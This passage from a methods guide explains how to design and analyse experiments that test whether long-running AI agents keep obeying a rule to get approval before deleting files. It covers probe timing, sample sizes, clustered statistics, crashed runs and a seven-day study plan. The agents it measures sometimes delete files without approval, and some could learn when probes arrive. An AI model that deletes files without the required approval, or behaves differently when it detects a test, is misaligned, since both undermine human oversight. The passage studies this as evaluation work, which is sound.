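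PASTA describes what happens as the number of measurements grows without limit, but a week includes only 28 measurements. A simpler argument works for a fixed run. If every moment of the week is equally likely to receive a probe, the mean result is correct on average over all the schedules the experimenter might have drawn, even if the agent changes during the week. Choosing one random time per block has the same property. Both arguments assume that the probes do not change the agent.

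### The case against Poisson timing

Many engineers concluded from PASTA that measurements should always have Poisson timing. Baccelli, Machiraju and colleagues dispute this in *The Role of PASTA in Network Measurement* (2006). They simulated packets waiting in a queue and measured the delay with Poisson timing, regular timing and several other kinds of random timing.

When the test packets had no size and so caused no extra delay, every kind of timing gave the correct average, except regular timing when the other traffic was also regular and the interval between test packets was an exact multiple of the traffic's own. Baccelli and colleagues prove that, for a stable system that the measurements do not disturb, a large class of random schedules is free of bias. In these schedules, the timing of early measurements is nearly independent of the timing of much later ones.

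Poisson timing was also less precise than regular timing in some of their simulations. When the delay changed slowly, two packets sent close together measured nearly the same delay, so the second added little information. Poisson timing produces many such pairs. In the seven-day example, about four gaps would be shorter than an hour, and the longest gap would average about 23 hours. With one random time per six-hour block, only about a third of weeks would have any gap under an hour.

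When the test packets had a real size and added to the queue, only Poisson timing measured the average delay without bias, but that delay included the extra waiting the test packets caused. In the paper's simplest queue, the average delay is *μ*/(1 − *ρ*), where *μ* is the average time to handle one packet and *ρ* is the share of time the queue is busy. If ordinary traffic keeps the queue busy half the time, the average delay is 2*μ*. Test packets that take up another tenth of the time raise it to 2.5*μ*. An engineer who wanted to know the delay without test packets would therefore get an accurate estimate of 2.5*μ* instead of 2*μ*.

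The same applies to in-line probes. Suppose frequent questions about the approval rule raise obedience from 70 to 86 percent. Poisson timing then gives an unbiased estimate of the 86 percent rate. A company that will not question its agents needs the 70 percent rate, which cannot be recovered from the probed runs alone, however the probes are timed.

The total error includes random error as well as bias. In one of their simulations, Poisson timing had a lower total error than regular timing only when the test packets added more than about 12 percent to the load. Random gaps between zero and twice the average gap gave a lower total error than both.

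Baccelli and colleagues recommend rare measurements, separated by random gaps with a minimum length. In one of their examples, each gap is between 0.9 and 1.1 times the average, which is too narrow a range for the agent. With an average of six hours, each gap would be between 5.4 and 6.6 hours, and after 27 gaps the probes would have drifted only about 1.8 hours from a fixed six-hour schedule. The proof that such a schedule does not stay in step with a cycle applies to very long runs, so most of the week's probes could still fall in one part of a six-hour cycle. Gaps between three and nine hours solve this because their range is as wide as the cycle, which makes each probe's position in the cycle independent of the last one's.

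They also prove that the bias from disturbing the system vanishes as measurements become rarer, provided that the system settles back to normal between them. An agent that records a probe in its memory file may never settle back, so spacing the probes further apart reduces their number but may not remove their effect.

Side-branch probes come much closer to the undisturbed case, and the original agent cannot anticipate them, so the experimenter can choose their schedule for coverage and precision alone. A good default is to send one at a random time in each block. For in-line probes, random gaps with a minimum length leave more time between disturbances, but Poisson timing is safer if the agent might learn the pattern.

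### How much the choice matters

Roughan compared the precision of Poisson and regular timing. If successive measurements are unrelated, Poisson timing over a fixed period is less precise only because the number of measurements varies. This raises the variance of the average by up to 32 percent when there are only a few measurements, and by about 2 percent when there are 50. For the 28 probes in the seven-day example, his formula gives an increase of about 4 percent. Drawing a fixed number of random times avoids this increase.

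Poisson timing loses more precision relative to regular timing when nearby measurements are correlated. Suppose the true rate of obedience drifts slowly around 70 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the correlation between two moments falls by about two thirds for every three hours between them. If each probe could measure the rate exactly, Roughan's formulas would give Poisson timing about 50 percent more variance than regular timing. But a staged request gives only a pass or a fail, and the randomness in that result is so much larger than the slow changes that the extra variance is only about 3 percent. For pass/fail probes, avoiding bias is therefore a much stronger reason than reducing variance to choose one schedule over another.

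A test on the Internet found little difference between Poisson and regular timing. Tariq, Dhamdhere and colleagues (2005), in *Poisson versus periodic path probing (or, does PASTA matter?)*, sent test packets between 23 computers around the world. Each session had 600 packets with Poisson timing and 600 at regular intervals, over the same period. The two median round-trip times were within 1 percent of each other in about 85 percent of sessions. In more than 90 percent of sessions, the distributions of round-trip times did not differ significantly.

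This result gives limited reassurance about agents. Tariq and colleagues did not know the true delays, so both methods could have been wrong in the same way, and they do not recommend regular timing based on this result. The two streams also shared a network, so any disturbance from one affected the other. Internet traffic combines the activity of many users, which tends to blur any single rhythm. An agent with one clean-up job at 2 a.m. has a much sharper cycle, and an experimenter has far fewer than 600 probes to average it out.

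### Hours, steps or tokens

Probe times can be randomized by the hour or by the agent's step count, and the two methods give different averages. Suppose the agent takes 900 steps during six busy hours each day and 100 during the other 18. It obeys the rule 60 percent of the time when busy and 90 percent otherwise.

If probes were sent at random hours, a quarter would reach the agent while it was busy, and the average would be 82.5 percent. If they were sent at random steps, 90 percent would reach it while it was busy, and the average would be 63 percent. Both averages are correct, but the first describes the agent at a random moment of the day, and the second describes a random piece of its work. A company worried about wrongly deleted files would usually care more about the second.

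A token clock is the best clock for studying compaction, because the compaction cycle is more regular in tokens than in hours. That regularity also makes it the worst clock for evenly spaced probes, which can fall into step with the cycle. If compaction triggers at 150,000 tokens and leaves a summary of 10,000, a new cycle begins every 140,000 tokens, and probes sent at that interval would always arrive when the context is equally full.

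The experimenter can also choose the point in the cycle directly, by sending some probes when the context is a quarter full, some when it is half full and some when it is nearly full. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how a developer's own program can decide when to compact. An experimenter could use this to compact at random times of day, so that the effects of a recent compaction aren't confused with those of the time of day. The agent would then compact on a different schedule from ordinary agents, which limits how far the results apply to them.

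As with switchbacks, an instruction can affect the clock used to time probes. If the agent writes more under B, probes timed by token count will come more often under B, and any disturbance they cause will be greater.

### Waiting for a convenient moment

Agent software often delivers messages only when the agent is idle. A scheduled prompt in Claude Code waits until the agent finishes its current response. OpenClaw's scheduled check also waits until the agent is idle, and Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes the same rule for the Hermes agent.

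This delay can undo randomisation. Suppose an agent repeatedly works for 50 minutes and then rests for 10. Five out of six randomly timed probes would come due while it was working, and all of those would reach it just as it finished. The experimenter would have many measurements of the agent just after a job and none from the middle of one.

Long jobs also skew the sample in two opposite ways. A five-hour job delays five times as many probes as a one-hour job, so the first delayed probe is more likely to follow a long job. But when several probes come due during the same job, Claude Code delivers the repeated prompt only once, so the busiest periods get fewer probes than planned.

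It is better to deliver the probe, or copy the agent, at the first break between the model's messages after the probe is due, since a long job usually has many such breaks. The experimenter should record both when each probe was due and when it arrived. If the delays are long, or longer under one condition than the other, the average probe result no longer describes the agent at a random time.

### Probes triggered by events

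Some questions concern a particular moment, such as whether the agent still follows the rule just after a compaction. Probes sent at random times would rarely land on that moment, so the experimenter can have the compaction trigger the probe. The results describe behaviour after compactions. They shouldn't be averaged with results from random times, because an agent compacts more often when it is busy, and the average would give its busy hours more weight.

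Paxson and colleagues describe geometric sampling, which selects each event with the same fixed probability. An experimenter could use it to probe after each compaction with a probability of one in four, so the agent cannot tell in advance which compactions will be followed by a probe. The unprobed compactions serve as a comparison, since the log shows what the agent normally does after them. They are a weaker comparison than whole runs without probes, because earlier probes may still affect the agent's behavior.

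### Finding a cycle nobody expected

Irregularly timed probes can detect cycles that regular probes would miss. With random timing, some probes fall close together, and a false slow cycle that fits the widely spaced probes will usually fail to fit the close ones.

The Lomb-Scargle method, which astronomers use because clouds and daylight interrupt their observations, makes this systematic. For each possible frequency, it fits a wave to the results at the times they were taken and calculates how much of their variation the wave explains. If *x*ᵢ is the result at time *t*ᵢ, *x̄* is the average result and *ω* is 2π times the frequency, the score is

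*P*(*ω*) = ½ [*C*²/Σcos² *ω*(*t*ᵢ − *τ*) + *S*²/Σsin² *ω*(*t*ᵢ − *τ*)],

where

*C* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*) cos *ω*(*t*ᵢ − *τ*) and *S* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*) sin *ω*(*t*ᵢ − *τ*).

The shift *τ* comes from tan(2*ωτ*) = Σsin 2*ωt*ᵢ / Σcos 2*ωt*ᵢ. It makes the score independent of when the experimenter starts the clock. A high score at 1/6 cycles per hour would suggest a six-hour cycle.

Roughan tested the method on about 1,000 measurements of a simulated queue with an added wave 1.5 times faster than the Nyquist frequency. Regular timing produced several peaks, with no way to tell from the data which was real, while Poisson timing produced only one, at the correct frequency. He also cites a study of variable stars that used 122 irregular observations to find a cycle about 100 times faster than the limit for regular ones.

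Those measurements carried far more information than pass-or-fail results do. If there is no cycle, *P* divided by the variance of the results averages about 1. With 28 probes, a wave that moves obedience 10 points either side of 70 percent adds only about 0.3 to this, which is too little to detect. In a search over 50 frequencies, chance alone produces a peak above 7 about 5 percent of the time, and it would take nearly 600 probes for the wave to add 7. The agent's log is a better place to look for a cycle, since it may contain hundreds of ordinary decisions.

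In *Network Measurements with Periodic and Poisson Sampling*, Ciavattone, Kowalski and colleagues combined 15-minute sequences of Poisson measurements with one-minute bursts of closely spaced regular ones, each starting at a random time. An experimenter could similarly send sparse probes at random times to estimate the average and, on a few randomly chosen occasions, send a probe to a new copy of the agent every 20 minutes for six hours. Each of these bursts would trace one whole compaction cycle without adding anything to the original agent's context.

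Cycles with a known cause are easier to check. The log records when each compaction happened, so the experimenter can group results from all runs by the time since the last compaction. If obedience is lower in the first hour after a compaction in most runs, the cycle is probably real, even if the compactions were too unevenly spaced for the Lomb-Scargle method to show a clear peak.

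## How many runs and probes are needed, and how should the results be analysed?

Hourly probes give 168 results in a week, and an agent's log may hold thousands of decisions. Results from one run share a history, so they are not independent. The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes that they are, and would make the interval too narrow. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, uses the term pseudoreplication for treating such results as independent. Its example is a million data packets from one simulated network, which are one experimental unit observed a million times.

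### Correlation between neighbouring probes

Suppose each hourly result has correlation *r* with the next, *r*² with the one after that, and so on. Then *n* results tell the experimenter about as much about the average as

*n*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

independent results would. Statisticians call this the effective sample size. With 168 probes and a correlation of 0.8, it is 168 × 0.2/1.8, or about 19. The true standard error is three times what the usual formula gives.

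Probing more often than hourly doesn't help. At half-hour intervals, the correlation between neighbouring probes rises to √0.8, or 0.89, so the week's 336 probes are still equivalent to only about 19 independent ones. A second week of hourly probes would raise that number to about 37.

The formula assumes that the correlation fades with time, but an agent's notes can keep even distant results correlated. If any two results from the same run have correlation *ρ*, then *n* results from one run are worth

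*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones for predicting how other runs will behave. With *ρ* = 0.05, 168 probes are worth 18, a thousand are worth just under 20, and no number can be worth more than 20. A single run can't reveal *ρ*, because there is no other run to compare it with.

### Results that come in groups

The design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of results in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. Temkit used it in the study of how earlier answers shift later ones. The 8,387 scores came from 63 test items, or about 133 per item, and scores for the same item had a correlation of 0.066. The design effect was therefore 1 + 132 × 0.066, or 9.7. Dividing 8,387 by this gives an effective sample size of about 864 (Temkit reports about 870).

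The scores are also grouped by model, with about 700 scores for each of the 12 models and a correlation of 0.026 within a model. That correlation is smaller, but the groups are so much larger that the design effect is about 19, which leaves roughly 440 effective scores. Allowing for both kinds of grouping leaves about 300. Temkit's figure of 870 therefore suits a claim about new test items given to the same 12 models, while a claim about models in general rests on less evidence.

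Agents that share a run, like those in Emergence World, also form a group. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) studied runs of eight agents, for which the design effect is 1 + 7*ρ*. If *ρ* were 0.5, the eight agents would count as fewer than two independent ones. The paper bases its main tests on one average per run.

### What the result should apply to

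A company that wants to know how its agent behaved last week needs only last week's run, and scoring more decisions from that run will make the answer more precise. To predict how the same model will do the same job next week, the company needs several runs. To support claims about agents in general, it also needs runs with different jobs and different models.

The same data can be strong evidence for one of these claims and weak evidence for another. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each. Treating a model's 495 attempts as independent gave an interval that was about half the correct width for predicting performance on new problems, but about twice the correct width for performance on the same 99 problems.

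The models solved about 80 percent of problems either every time or never, so repeating a problem reveals little about how they would do on new ones. Even unlimited repeats would narrow that interval by only 14 percent for the median model.

Repeated runs matter more when agents do longer work. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on scientific tasks in 432 configurations, five times each. On the three tasks they pooled, differences between identical runs made up about 54 percent of the variance in scores, even after they excluded runs that barely beat a trivial answer.

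### Adding probes, runs, jobs or models

Suppose every run works under both instructions and gives its own estimate of B's lead. With *M* models, *J* jobs, *N* runs in total and *P* probes per run, the variance of the average lead is roughly

*v*(model)/*M* + *v*(job)/*J* + *v*(run)/*N* + *v*(probe)/(*N* × *P*).

The first three variances measure how much B's true lead differs between models, jobs and runs. The last measures random variation in pass/fail results. If agents obey 60 percent of the time under A and 80 percent under B, with half the probes under each, *v*(probe) is 8,000. The table uses invented values of 64, 36 and 100 for the model, job and run variances. It leaves out the model term when a claim is only about the tested model, and the job term when a claim is only about the tested job.

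| Design | Standard error for this model and job | For this model on other jobs | For other models and jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 runs, 40 probes each | 7.7 | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| 5 runs, 80 probes each | 6.3 | 8.7 | 11.8 |
| 10 runs, 40 probes each | 5.5 | 8.1 | 11.4 |
| 10 runs spread over 5 jobs | – | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| 10 runs spread over 5 jobs and 5 models | – | – | 7.1 |

More probes and more runs both help when the claim is about one model doing one job. But if only one model is tested, the standard error of a claim about other models can't fall below 8 points, however many probes and runs are added. This problem can't be detected from that model's data, because they contain no information about how models differ.

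Zhou and colleagues also derive the best number of repeats per problem for a fixed budget. Applied to probes within runs, their formula becomes

*P* = √[(*v*(probe)/*v*(run)) × (cost of a run/cost of a probe)].

If starting a run uses as many resources as 20 probes, the best number of probes per run is √(80 × 20) = 40. In-line probes can also change the agent, which is a reason to use fewer.

When each run has only one condition, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *d* requires roughly 16*s*²/*d*² runs per condition, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs. With *s* = 10 points, as in the seven-day example, detecting a 20-point difference takes about four runs per condition, a 10-point difference 16 and a 5-point difference 64. The four-run case needs one or two extra runs per condition because the experimenter has to estimate *s* from so few. In the software-repair tests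 by Bjarnason and colleagues, the score for the whole set of tasks had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between repeats. By the same rule, detecting a 2-point improvement would take nine repeats per agent, and a 1-point improvement 36.

### A regression with terms for condition, period and run

Suppose the experimenter flips a coin for each of eight runs to decide whether the agent works under condition A or condition B first. Each invented score is the percentage of occasions on which the agent obeyed the approval rule.

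| Run | Order | First half | Second half | Second minus first | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A then B | 47 | 71 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | A then B | 70 | 73 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | A then B | 58 | 73 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | A then B | 65 | 67 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | B then A | 88 | 48 | −40 | 40 |
| 6 | B then A | 69 | 52 | −17 | 17 |
| 7 | B then A | 86 | 53 | −33 | 33 |
| 8 | B then A | 77 | 51 | −26 | 26 |

The regression describes the score of run *i* in half *t* as

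*y*ᵢₜ = *u*ᵢ + *p*ₜ + *β* × *B*ᵢₜ + *e*ᵢₜ.

Here *u*ᵢ is the run's own level, *p*ₜ is the period effect, and *B*ᵢₜ is 1 under instruction B and 0 under A. The experimenter wants to estimate *β*, which is B's lead over A. The last term, *e*ᵢₜ, is what the other terms leave unexplained.

With two halves per run, you can do the calculation by hand. Subtracting the first half from the second removes *u*ᵢ. The average difference is 11 for the runs that began with A, which estimates the period change plus *β*, and −29 for the others, which estimates the period change minus *β*. Half the difference between 11 and −29 gives an estimate of 20 for *β*, and half their sum gives a period change of −9. As before, the estimate of *β* also includes half of any carryover gap.

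Standard errors should be clustered by run, which treats each run as one unit. Statistical software multiplies each residual (the part of a score the model leaves unexplained) by the part of the condition variable that run and half don't predict. It then adds these products within each run and squares each total. Residuals that lean the same way throughout a run therefore count as one large error instead of many small ones. Seven daily scores per run would give 56 rows of data, but still only eight clusters.

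Grouped standard errors are too small when there are few groups. Here the basic formula gives a standard error of 3.1 points. The usual correction raises it to 3.6, and the 95 percent interval runs from 11 to 29 points.

Grouping the errors cannot work with a single run, because there is only one group. Schmid and Yang instead include a straight-line trend over time and let each error depend on the one before it, with

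*e*ⱼ = *r* × *e*ⱼ₋₁ + new random error.

The result is then only as reliable as the assumptions about the trend and the fading correlation, and it applies only to that run. To draw conclusions about new patients, Schmid and Yang combine many single-patient trials and treat each patient's effect as a draw from a common distribution. An experimenter could do the same with runs.

### A randomisation test

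A randomisation test relies on the coin flips instead of a model of the errors. It starts from the hypothesis that the instruction made no difference to any score. If so, the 16 scores in the table would have been the same however the coins had landed, and only their A and B labels would have changed.

The experimenter first calculates a summary, such as the average of B minus A over the eight runs, which is 20. Eight independent fair coins can land in 2⁸, or 256, equally likely ways. For each of these outcomes, the experimenter relabels the halves to match the coins, keeps the scores fixed and recalculates the average. The p-value is the share of the 256 averages that are at least as far from zero as 20.

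B beat A in all eight runs, so no relabelling gives an average above 20. Only the actual assignment and its mirror image, which gives −20, are that far from zero. The p-value is therefore 2/256, or 0.008. A one-sided test, which counts only results in B's favour, gives 1/256, or 0.004. These are the smallest p-values the two tests can give with eight coin flips, however strong the effect.

Bojinov and colleagues use the same test for switchbacks. In the seven-day example, the 26 coin flips for a six-hour carryover allow 67 million paths, so the experimenter would test a random sample of them. The five flips for a day-long carryover allow only 32 paths, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.06, and the experiment could never reach the usual 5 percent threshold.

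Their printed procedure counts only paths whose result is larger than the observed one, which would give a p-value of zero for the eight runs above. The count should also include ties and the observed path itself.

The relabelling must follow the procedure used to assign runs to orders. If the experimenter had required exactly four runs in each order, there would be only 70 possible assignments, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value would be 2/70, or about 0.03. Shuffling the labels of individual probes would be wrong, because the probes were not randomised individually.

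The test can also give an interval for B's lead, if that lead is the same in every run. The experimenter subtracts a proposed lead from every B score, repeats the test, and keeps the values that the test doesn't reject. For the eight runs, the interval is 8.5 to about 32 points. It is wider than the regression's interval because the plain average leaves the period effect in each run's difference.

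### Resampling whole task sequences

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) compares memory systems for agents using another method that accounts for groups. The agents worked through sequences of four to six linked episodes. For example, a customer might agree a refund in one episode, revise the amount in another and ask for payment in a third. Each memory system received the same sequences.

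Mishra and Mishra used a clustered bootstrap to get an interval for the difference between two systems. They drew 10,000 random samples of whole sequences, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference for each sample. Drawing whole sequences keeps linked episodes together, so a sequence that suits one system counts as one piece of evidence.

When facts changed partway through, a memory that rewrote its summary after each episode scored higher than one that searched old records. The lead was 44 points for GPT-4.1 mini (95 percent interval 36 to 53), 38 for GPT-4.1 and 28 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (15 to 43). Haiku's lead came entirely from one of the three kinds of work tested, where it was 70 points. Resampling sequences cannot estimate what the lead would be on a fourth kind of work.

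The bootstrap also needs more than a handful of groups, because three groups allow only ten different resamples. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) had three runs per condition and warns that its intervals are closer to the range of observed results than to true 95 percent intervals.

### Runs that crash, stop early or skip probes

Dropping unfinished runs is safe only if the reason they stopped is unrelated to the results they would have produced. Suppose agents that forget the approval rule sometimes delete a file they need and crash. In the invented example below, each instruction has ten runs, and the obedience given for crashed runs is what the experimenter would have seen if those runs had continued.

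| | Instruction A | Instruction B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that finish | 6, averaging 70 | 9, averaging 82 | 12 |
| Runs that crash | 4, averaging 45 | 1, at 62 | |
| All runs | 60 | 80 | 20 |

Dropping the crashed runs cuts B's lead from 20 points to 12, because the crashes remove A's worst runs. Adding more runs would not fix this.

The same problem arose in a diet trial that Schmid and Yang analysed, in which 24 of 54 children with inflammatory bowel disease withdrew before completing both test diets. The diets almost certainly reduced pain among the 21 who finished all four periods, but not among those who withdrew. Analysing only the finishers would have overstated the diets' benefit for the whole group.

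In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiments, agents that ran out of time received no score. Between 62 and 95 percent of runs finished, depending on the task. For the two smaller models, more time raised the share of runs that finished but lowered the average score of finished runs. Extra time may have let weak attempts finish and enter the average. But the pattern largely held among configurations that finished under every time limit, so the weak attempts are unlikely to be the full explanation.

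Many benchmarks separate failures of the agent from failures of the equipment. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) scores crashes and timeouts caused by the agent, but replaces runs lost to faults such as a broken connection to the model. It chooses which runs to count by their completion time and status, never by their scores. This rule works well if equipment faults are equally likely under each condition. But an instruction that makes the agent send more requests may also cause more connection failures, so the experimenter should report equipment faults separately for each condition. These faults can be numerous, and *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) had to exclude about 27 percent of trials because of them.

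*SpatialBench* (2025) counts every crash as a failure and calls this conservative. It makes sense when the aim is to finish a task. It makes less sense for obedience, since a crashed agent has neither obeyed nor broken the rule. The experimenter can instead report these results:

- the number of runs that finished under each condition, with the reasons the others stopped
- a result that every run has, such as whether it reached day seven without an unapproved deletion
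- a comparison over the days before the first crash, when no run is missing
- the range of answers that the missing scores could produce.

In the example, the four missing A scores could be anywhere from 0 to 100, so A's average is between 42 and 82. B's average is between 74 and 84. B's lead could therefore be anywhere from −8 to 42 points, which is too wide a range to settle the question from the finished runs without further assumptions.

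The experimenter should likewise keep a row for every scheduled probe, including skipped ones, and record why any result is missing, because missing results can depend on the condition. If B keeps the agent busier, more probes may go undelivered. The share of unreadable answers can differ too. In Temkit's study, 9.7 percent of answers without a history were unreadable, compared with 6.3 percent after mostly "no" answers. Filling in the unreadable answers in the least favourable way reduced the overall effect from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.03, and filling them in the most favourable way raised it to 0.32.

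### When the provider changes the model

The model may change during a study. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in 19 months while the name stayed the same. Only two of the nine providers they examined published a central list of which dated version each general name pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model being served was the one described in its safety tests.

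Requesting a dated model version helps keep the model constant during a study, but may not be enough. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment on the same dated version of GPT-4o. The main measure averaged 1.18 over eight repeats in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight in June. According to the paper, a silent update is the only plausible explanation. Eight exact zeros could also come from a fault in the test software, but either cause would have ruined a study that ran condition A in May and condition B in June.

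Running both conditions over the same dates prevents this, because a change then affects both. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reran its baseline agent alongside every batch of new agents. On one set of tasks, the baseline succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 of 512 in another. The gap of 1.2 percentage points was within the variation expected by chance, so it showed no sign of drift between sessions.

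The experimenter should also save the model name and any version code returned with each reply, and ask the model the same questions every day in a new conversation. If the answers change suddenly on day four, the experimenter can add a term to the regression for before and after that day. The experimenter can also estimate B's lead separately for each version, because if the leads differ, their average won't describe either version.

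## What does a complete plan for a seven-day study look like?

Suppose the company in the seven-day example is about to start new agents and will give each one a single instruction, A or B, for the whole week. It wants to know whether the agents will obey the approval rule more often under B than under A. The end of the week matters most, because by then repeated compaction may have weakened or removed the rule.

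The target quantity is therefore B's lead over A, in percentage points, during the last three days of a run with one instruction throughout and no in-line probes. Every nightly clean-up offers each agent the same 20 expired files. The log shows whether the agent asked before deleting a file, deleted it without asking, or left it alone. Obedience is the share of files the agent asked about, out of all those it either asked about or deleted without asking. The experimenter reports untouched files separately.

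The target has to specify both conditions being compared. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents plans specifying which of two records to read first. One model chose record A 91 percent of the time when the plan favoured A, 85 percent with no plan, and less than 1 percent when the plan favoured B. Comparing only the plan favouring A with no plan would have suggested that plans had almost no effect. The result without a plan also depended on the order of the records. In another test, reversing the list cut the same model's choice of record A from 97 percent to zero, so the 20 files should appear in the same order in every run.

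### Choosing among the designs

The experimenter can choose a design by asking four questions in order and stopping at the first yes.

| Question | Design if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Must the result apply to a whole run under one condition, or does either condition leave something the experimenter can't undo? | Separate runs |
| Can the experimenter copy the agent and everything it depends on? | Copies from saved points |
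| Is there money for ten or more runs, and a reason to expect equal carryover from both conditions? | Crossover, with half the runs in each order |
| Does carryover end within about a hundredth of the run? | Switchback |

If every answer is no, the experimenter can describe what the agent did after a switch, but can't reliably estimate the effect of the condition.

In the seven-day study, the answer to the first question is yes, so the main comparison uses separate runs. The company also wants to know what happens if it moves agents already working under A to B midweek, so a few runs switch instructions halfway. Most of the probes are given to copies of the agents.

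Trials on a single patient leave out sequences such as AAAA and BBBB because, as Konigorski and colleagues explain, a patient who receives only one treatment provides no comparison. In a study with many agent runs, the runs that never switch conditions provide the main comparison.

### The schedule

The study has 40 runs of 168 hours, each starting at 9 a.m. on a Monday. Each run has its own copy of the company's files and receives the same scripted requests from colleagues.

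| Runs | Hours 0–84 | Hours 84–168 | Probes during the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A | A | None |
| 8 | B | B | None |
| 4 | A | A | 14, each to a new copy |
| 4 | B | B | 14, each to a new copy |
| 4 | A | A | About 9, in-line |
| 4 | B | B | About 9, in-line |
| 4 | A | B | None |
| 4 | B | A | None |

Ten runs start in each of four weeks, and each week includes a quarter of the runs from every row, so a change to the hosted model in week three would affect all the groups alike. The experimenter randomly assigns each week's ten runs to the rows, saves the list before the study begins, and follows it.

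At hour 84, on Thursday evening, every run pauses and reloads its system prompt, even if the instruction stays the same. The agents keep their contexts and memory files, as they would if a company changed their instructions in the middle of a job. The analysis excludes hours 0 to 12, while the agents settle in, and hours 84 to 96, when the pause may disturb them. This leaves two stretches of 72 hours, each with three clean-ups. In the runs that switch instructions, results from the second stretch reflect both the new instruction and any lasting effects of the old one.

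In eight runs, the probes stay in the agent's history. The first comes at a random time in the first 24 hours, and each later gap is equally likely to be any length from 6 to 30 hours. The minimum leaves time for ordinary work between probes, and the 24-hour range of gap lengths covers both the daily cycle and the six-hour one. In one run, the probes might fall at hours 15.2, 36.9, 46.3, 73.4, 86.2, 104.7, 112.6, 137.2 and 153.5. They are the three staged requests from earlier (tidying a folder, freeing up disk space and deleting a colleague's drafts), reshuffled after every three probes.

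In another eight runs, the experimenter copies the agent at one random time in each 12-hour block, sends the copy one of the same requests, and then discards the copy. After hour 168, the experimenter sends every run a final staged request and then asks the direct question about the rule.

A smaller test separates the effect of a probe's content from the effect of the interruption. On a random evening in each of the eight runs that supply copies, the experimenter starts six copies from one saved point. Two receive a staged request, two receive a placebo (an unrelated message of the same length) and two receive nothing. All six then work for 12 hours, including a clean-up. If results vary as much as in the earlier copying example, the interval for the difference between the request and the placebo would extend about 7 points either side of the estimate.

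### What the runs can measure

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the main runs give these standard errors.

| Question | Runs compared | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| How far does B lead at the end of a week under one instruction? | 12 and 12 | 4.1 |
| How far does B lead in the first half? | 16 and 16 | 3.5 |
| What does moving from A to B midweek do? | 4 and 12 | 5.8 |
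| What does half a week under B leave behind under A? | 4 and 12 | 5.8 |
| What do in-line probes do, averaged over A and B? | 8 and 24 | 4.1 |

If B's true lead is 20 points, the 95 percent interval for the main comparison would typically run from about 12 to 28. The study has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 12-point lead and a 65 percent chance of detecting a 10-point lead. The study is too small to show whether in-line probes help A more than B, because that comparison has a standard error of about 8 points.

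### The budget

| Item | Number | Agent-days |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot runs | 6 | 42 |
| Main runs | 40 | 280 |
| Copies that receive a staged request, at an hour each | 112 | 5 |
| Copies for the placebo test | 48 | 24 |
| In-line probes | About 74 | Included in the main runs |
| Final staged requests and direct questions | 80 | 2 |
| Total | | About 353 |

The copies take up less than a tenth of the agent time. An experimenter who can do only 24 main runs should keep the 12 under A and the 12 under B that have no in-line probes. The main comparison would be just as precise, but the study would no longer measure the effects of in-line probes or a midweek switch.

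### A rehearsal on invented data

Before paying for any of this, the experimenter can write a short program that invents 40 runs with a known lead for B and puts them through the schedule:

1. Draw each run's own level of obedience at random, with a standard deviation of 8 points.
2. Add B's lead, and lower obedience slightly at each compaction, with compactions about six hours apart.
3. Turn the rates into separate results for the 60 files in each stretch and for every probe. This raises the spread of run scores to about 10 points.
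4. Pass the results to the script that will analyse the real data, and save its estimate and interval.

The program repeats these steps 2,000 times for each known effect. The table lists the results to expect if the schedule and script work as intended.

| Effect built into the data | Expected result |
|---|---|
| No difference between A and B | A significant difference in about 5 percent of repeats |
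| B leads by 20 points | An average estimate of 20, with about 95 percent of intervals containing 20 |
| Half a week under B adds 12 points under A | An average estimate of 12, significant in slightly under half of repeats |
| Obedience moves smoothly between 60 percent at each compaction and 80 midway | Probes on copies average 70 percent, with no trend over the week |

The design measures the carryover in the third row correctly on average, but a single study would miss it about half the time. An experimenter who needs to detect it should add more switching runs.

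The invented data should also break the plan's assumptions, as *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) recommends for testing an analysis plan. One version could make forgetful agents crash, as in the earlier example of unfinished runs. Other versions should vary the spread between runs, because six pilot runs measure it poorly. If the standard deviation were 15 points instead of 10, the smallest lead the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting would rise from 12 points to 18.

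A rehearsal can reveal a weak design while it is still easy to change. In *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026), 2,000 simulated repeats showed, without any real model answering a question, that a baseline design would usually fail to establish its target. According to the paper, simulation cannot show how real models' answers vary or detect a change in a provider's model.

### Placebos and run records in recent studies

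Some recent studies already use parts of this plan. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hint helped agents with long security tasks. The study ran each of 92 versions of one task three times, once with the hint, once with a placebo that had the same number of bytes and lines but no useful content, and once with no message.

Before starting, the researchers stored the order of all 276 runs and finalized the messages, code and analysis plan. Their software would not run if someone had changed the protected files. An append-only ledger recorded each run's preparation, execution and scoring, so nobody could overwrite a failed run with a later success.

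Seven runs failed because of a software fault, and the researchers neither repeated nor replaced them. Five were placebo runs and none had received the hint, so leaving them out could have biased the result. The researchers reran the analysis twice, counting the five placebo runs once as successes and once as failures, and reached the same conclusion both times.

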